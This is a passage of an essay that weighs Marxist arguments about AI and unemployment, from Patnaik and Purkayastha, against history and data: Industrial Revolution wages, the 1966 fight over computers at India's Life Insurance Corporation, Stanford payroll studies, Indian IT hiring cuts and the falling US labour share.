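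Some invented prices make the difference clearer. Suppose each of the 100 workers makes one item a day, which sells for 1,000 rupees, and earns 500 rupees. AI then doubles output per worker, but customers still want 100 items at the old price. Leaving aside the cost of materials and of the AI itself, the daily accounts look like this:

| | Workers | Hours each | Total wages (rupees) | Left after wages (rupees) |
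|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 8 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Work shared out | 100 | 4 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Half dismissed | 50 | 8 | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| Half dismissed, pay falls 10% | 50 | 8 | 22,500 | 77,500 |

The technology is identical in the last three rows. Patnaik therefore thinks the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, were right that machinery caused unemployment but mistakenly blamed the machines instead of capitalism.

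The usual reply to the Luddites goes back to the English economist David Ricardo. As Patnaik describes it, machinery raises profits, capitalists invest the extra profit, and the new investment eventually creates more jobs than the machines destroyed. Patnaik objects that if new machines keep arriving, each wave of dismissals begins before the economy has recovered from the last, so the recovery may never come. He also argues that capitalists invest when they expect to sell more, not just because profits are high. In the example, the dismissed workers have 25,000 rupees a day less to spend. If the owner saves the money, shops sell less and nobody has a reason to build another factory.

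Ricardo was more pessimistic than this suggests. In 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* conceding that machinery could seriously harm workers. In *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, Liu therefore groups him with Marx as someone who thought capitalism inherently tends to displace workers.

Patnaik's argument is weakest where it assumes that the owner keeps the savings. If rivals buy the same AI, competition could push the price down from 1,000 rupees to 750. Customers who buy 100 items would then save 25,000 rupees, the same amount the dismissed workers lost, and could spend it on other things that people have to make. The cheaper item may also sell better. At 150 sales a day the employer would need 75 workers, though sales would have to double to 200 to keep all 100. Total spending therefore need not fall, although the new jobs may not suit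 the people who lost the old ones, and AI may do the new jobs too.

Patnaik also says there is "no earthly reason" for investment to rise when machines arrive, but AI has raised investment because it requires new data centres. Axios reported in November 2026 that the US economy had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, partly because of investment in AI. That boom may end, and construction workers leave once a data centre is finished, but for now AI is adding to demand.

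Patnaik gives two reasons why unemployment in Europe did not keep rising as machines replaced workers after 1800. Fifty million Europeans emigrated before the First World War, many of them to land that settlers had taken from its inhabitants. European factories also sold goods in India and China that put local craftsmen out of work, in effect exporting Europe's unemployment. Neither option is open to India today. This is a serious point about the nineteenth century, when many Indian weavers were ruined. It explains less about the United States, which took in many of the emigrants, mechanised quickly and kept adding jobs long after cheap land had run out.

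### Wages and hours in industrial Britain

British workers waited a long time for their share. The economic historian Robert Allen, in *Engels' Pause* (2009), found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages by only 12%. According to The News Minute's *Will AI destroy jobs?*, the average working year also lengthened, reaching 3,115 hours by 1800 and 3,366 by about 1830, or roughly 65 hours a week without a holiday. The article describes three generations of falling living standards. Allen's figures suggest that average pay rose slightly, but that was poor compensation for five more hours a week. NewsClick's *When the 'Fourth Industrial Revolution' Comes Knocking* quotes the historian E.P. Thompson, who made a similar point about workers earning more but losing security and leisure.

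Averages also hide how unevenly the machines affected workers. Cheap machine-spun yarn at first brought handloom weavers more business, because there was more yarn to weave. Then the power loom took their trade away. A translator who works faster with AI this year may gain work, as the weavers first did, or lose it, as they did later, and can't easily tell which.

Roy (2026), in *Marx, New Technology and New Society*, offers a reason why working hours might rise when machines save labour. The owner of an expensive machine wants to recover its cost before a better one makes it obsolete, and so runs it for as many hours a day as possible. If a machine costs a million rupees and lasts two years, running it for 16 hours a day instead of eight halves its cost per hour. This explains the spinning mill better than the data centre, because a mill needed people beside the machines all night, but an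 AI model can answer customers overnight while the staff are asleep.

After 1840 British wages began to catch up, and by Allen's estimate they grew faster than output per worker for the rest of the century. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that technology had changed direction. Early textile machines mostly replaced people, while later inventions such as the railways created new kinds of work. Workers also gained unions and, eventually, the vote. According to the Kautilya School of Public Policy, Acemoglu, Johnson and David Autor now argue for AI that makes workers' expertise more valuable, and warn that "even more automation" will magnify the pain.

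Purkayastha would agree with them about bargaining power but not about how much choice there is in the technology, since he argues in his book that social choices shape a machine only late and in minor ways. If he is right, the main question left is who owns the machine. His 2016 claim that technology always works against people under capitalism is hard to reconcile with the British record, because wages rose for decades while capitalists still owned the mills. However, those gains took about sixty years to arrive, which is longer than a working life.

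### The fight over computers in Calcutta

India has its own precedent from 1966, when the insurance employees' union stopped the state-owned Life Insurance Corporation from installing computers in Calcutta. The government then appointed a committee, which recommended that employers negotiate with unions before bringing computers in. The corporation eventually installed them after talks with the union. People's Democracy's *Thinking Together* (2003) defended the fight, while acknowledging that computers had since created jobs in the IT industry. Chatterjee (2026), in *Reconfiguring the Social*, likewise argues that unions were objecting to the uneven social effects of technology, and rejects the common story that the Indian left simply feared modernity.

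The 2003 column is a party's account of its own side's victory, and it includes no estimate of how many jobs the union saved or what the delay cost policyholders. Even so, the episode fills a gap in Purkayastha's writing. The insurer planned to cut staff even though it was publicly owned, and the clerks got a say because their union could refuse to cooperate.

### Are jobs disappearing?

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, employment fell by 13% relative to less exposed work after late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The fall was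 concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do the work for them rather than to help them do it.

The researchers compared workers within the same company, so company-wide cuts at struggling companies don't fully explain the result. But companies that had hired too many junior programmers during the pandemic might have cut back on them anyway. The data also track jobs rather than people, so a young programmer missing from the payroll may have found other work. Pay had changed much less than employment, so it was not clear that Patnaik's second step, in which unemployment lowers the wages of those still working, had happened.

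Employment can fall among the youngest workers while growing overall. Hindustan Times' *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* (2026) argues that AI's first effects on employment look positive. Outlook Business' *Are Silicon Valley Techbros Overhyping the AI Job Threat?* cites studies from the International Labour Organization, the US Federal Reserve and LinkedIn suggesting that AI changes more jobs than it eliminates, and adds that companies find AI a convenient excuse for restructuring.

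Call centres come closer to Purkayastha's prediction. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that global call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call centres found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Marx would have expected roughly this outcome. The timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused the decline, and some of the work may have moved to cheaper countries. The Philippine industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, The Straits Times reported in November 2026.

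Indian IT companies have cut back mainly by hiring fewer graduates. Wipro hired 38,000 in the year to March 2023 and 10,000 in the year to March 2025, a fall of 74%, according to NDTV's *The Great Indian IT Crash*. A survey by the staffing firm TeamLease Digital put the drop across the industry at 30%, from 230,000 to 160,000. Wipro's figure makes the fall look worse than it was, because companies everywhere had been hiring heavily after the pandemic. The News Minute's *Will AI replace me?* concludes that AI alone cannot explain the job cuts in Indian technology companies, although the industry is changing in ways that hurt its employees.

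That boom is a less convincing explanation now. CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs, India's IT industry grapples with developing future talent* (2026) reported in October that the biggest companies were still hiring far fewer graduates, because AI had changed the skills they wanted. Earlier warnings were premature. In 2018 the business federation FICCI forecast that 20 to 35% of jobs in Indian IT and outsourcing would face an "existential threat" by 2022, but around that time Wipro was hiring its 38,000. That offers little reassurance now, because the models of 2026 can do much of what a new graduate used to do.

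Even industry leaders now talk about AI as a threat to jobs. Narayana Murthy, another founder of Infosys, wants India to turn AI "from a job eliminator into a job creator" (Bhardwaj, 2026). He recommends modernising old computer systems and building affordable AI for hospitals, schools, farms and small businesses. These proposals apply the new-tasks argument, but they would help an engineer who can do the new work more than a call-centre agent who can't.

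### Who still needs the skill?

The classic account of deskilling is *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), by the American Marxist Harry Braverman. He believed that managers take the planning out of a job and leave workers to carry out instructions, partly because divided work is cheaper. Suppose two hours of an eight-hour day require an expert paid 200 rupees an hour, and anyone could do the rest for 80 an hour. Hiring the expert for the whole day costs 1,600 rupees, while splitting the job costs 880.

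*Generative AI at Work*, which Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond published in 2025, is a good test of this idea. They followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that was introducing an AI assistant to suggest replies. The company had trained the assistant on earlier conversations, including those of its best agents. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, and assisted agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

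This is close to what Purkayastha described in 2016, when he wrote about the skill of experienced workers passing into a machine. Four months of experience no longer set one agent apart from another, which should make agents easier to replace. Braverman expected workers to end up knowing less, but these agents seem to have learned from the suggestions, because they still did better when the system was down. The study doesn't show what happened to their pay in the long run. A company could use the gain to raise wages or to hire people for less, and the agents' productivity would look the same either way.

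Translators have had a worse experience, according to NewsClick's *AI: The New Frontier of Class Struggle*, an article by an IT worker, not Purkayastha. Companies have cut translators' rates, saying that they now only correct a machine's mistakes, yet many end up rewriting whole sentences and working as much as before. The writer also describes Indian workers who check AI output for low pay so that developers can train better models. AI has created these tasks, but they are not the sort of new task that Acemoglu and Johnson have in mind. The article has no figures on how common either practice is. Brian Merchant, who wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites, has interviewed hundreds of workers affected by AI and also sees employers using it as leverage over them (Bateman and Merchant, 2026, a Carnegie Endowment podcast). Such interviews are good evidence of what employers do, but people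 harmed by AI are more likely to seek out a journalist writing about it.

Cutting junior jobs could also destroy skills that companies still need. Experts told CNA that India may run short of experienced IT workers because today's graduates aren't getting the chance to gain experience. Programmers usually learn to judge a large system by first fixing small faults in it. If AI fixes those faults, a company saves a junior's salary now but may have nobody to promote in ten years.

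### The workers' share

American workers are getting a smaller share of national income. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. That put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This looks like the result Patnaik predicts, but the share had been falling gradually for years before ChatGPT, and economists have also blamed weaker unions, imports and the growth of a few very profitable companies.

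The AI boom could lower labour's share of national income without replacing any workers. When a cloud company buys chips from Nvidia, most of the price becomes profit and relatively little becomes wages, so a surge in chip sales shifts income towards owners. That would support Purkayastha's argument about rent more than his argument about machines taking jobs.

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be rising quickly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that it was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. Productivity also moves with the business cycle, and a company may spend years reorganising before a new technology makes it more productive, so a modest rise doesn't rule out larger effects later. Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported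 in December 2026. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies said AI had affected their operating profit, no more than the year before. Because so many companies have yet to see a difference, their use of AI probably explains little of the fall in the national labour share so far.
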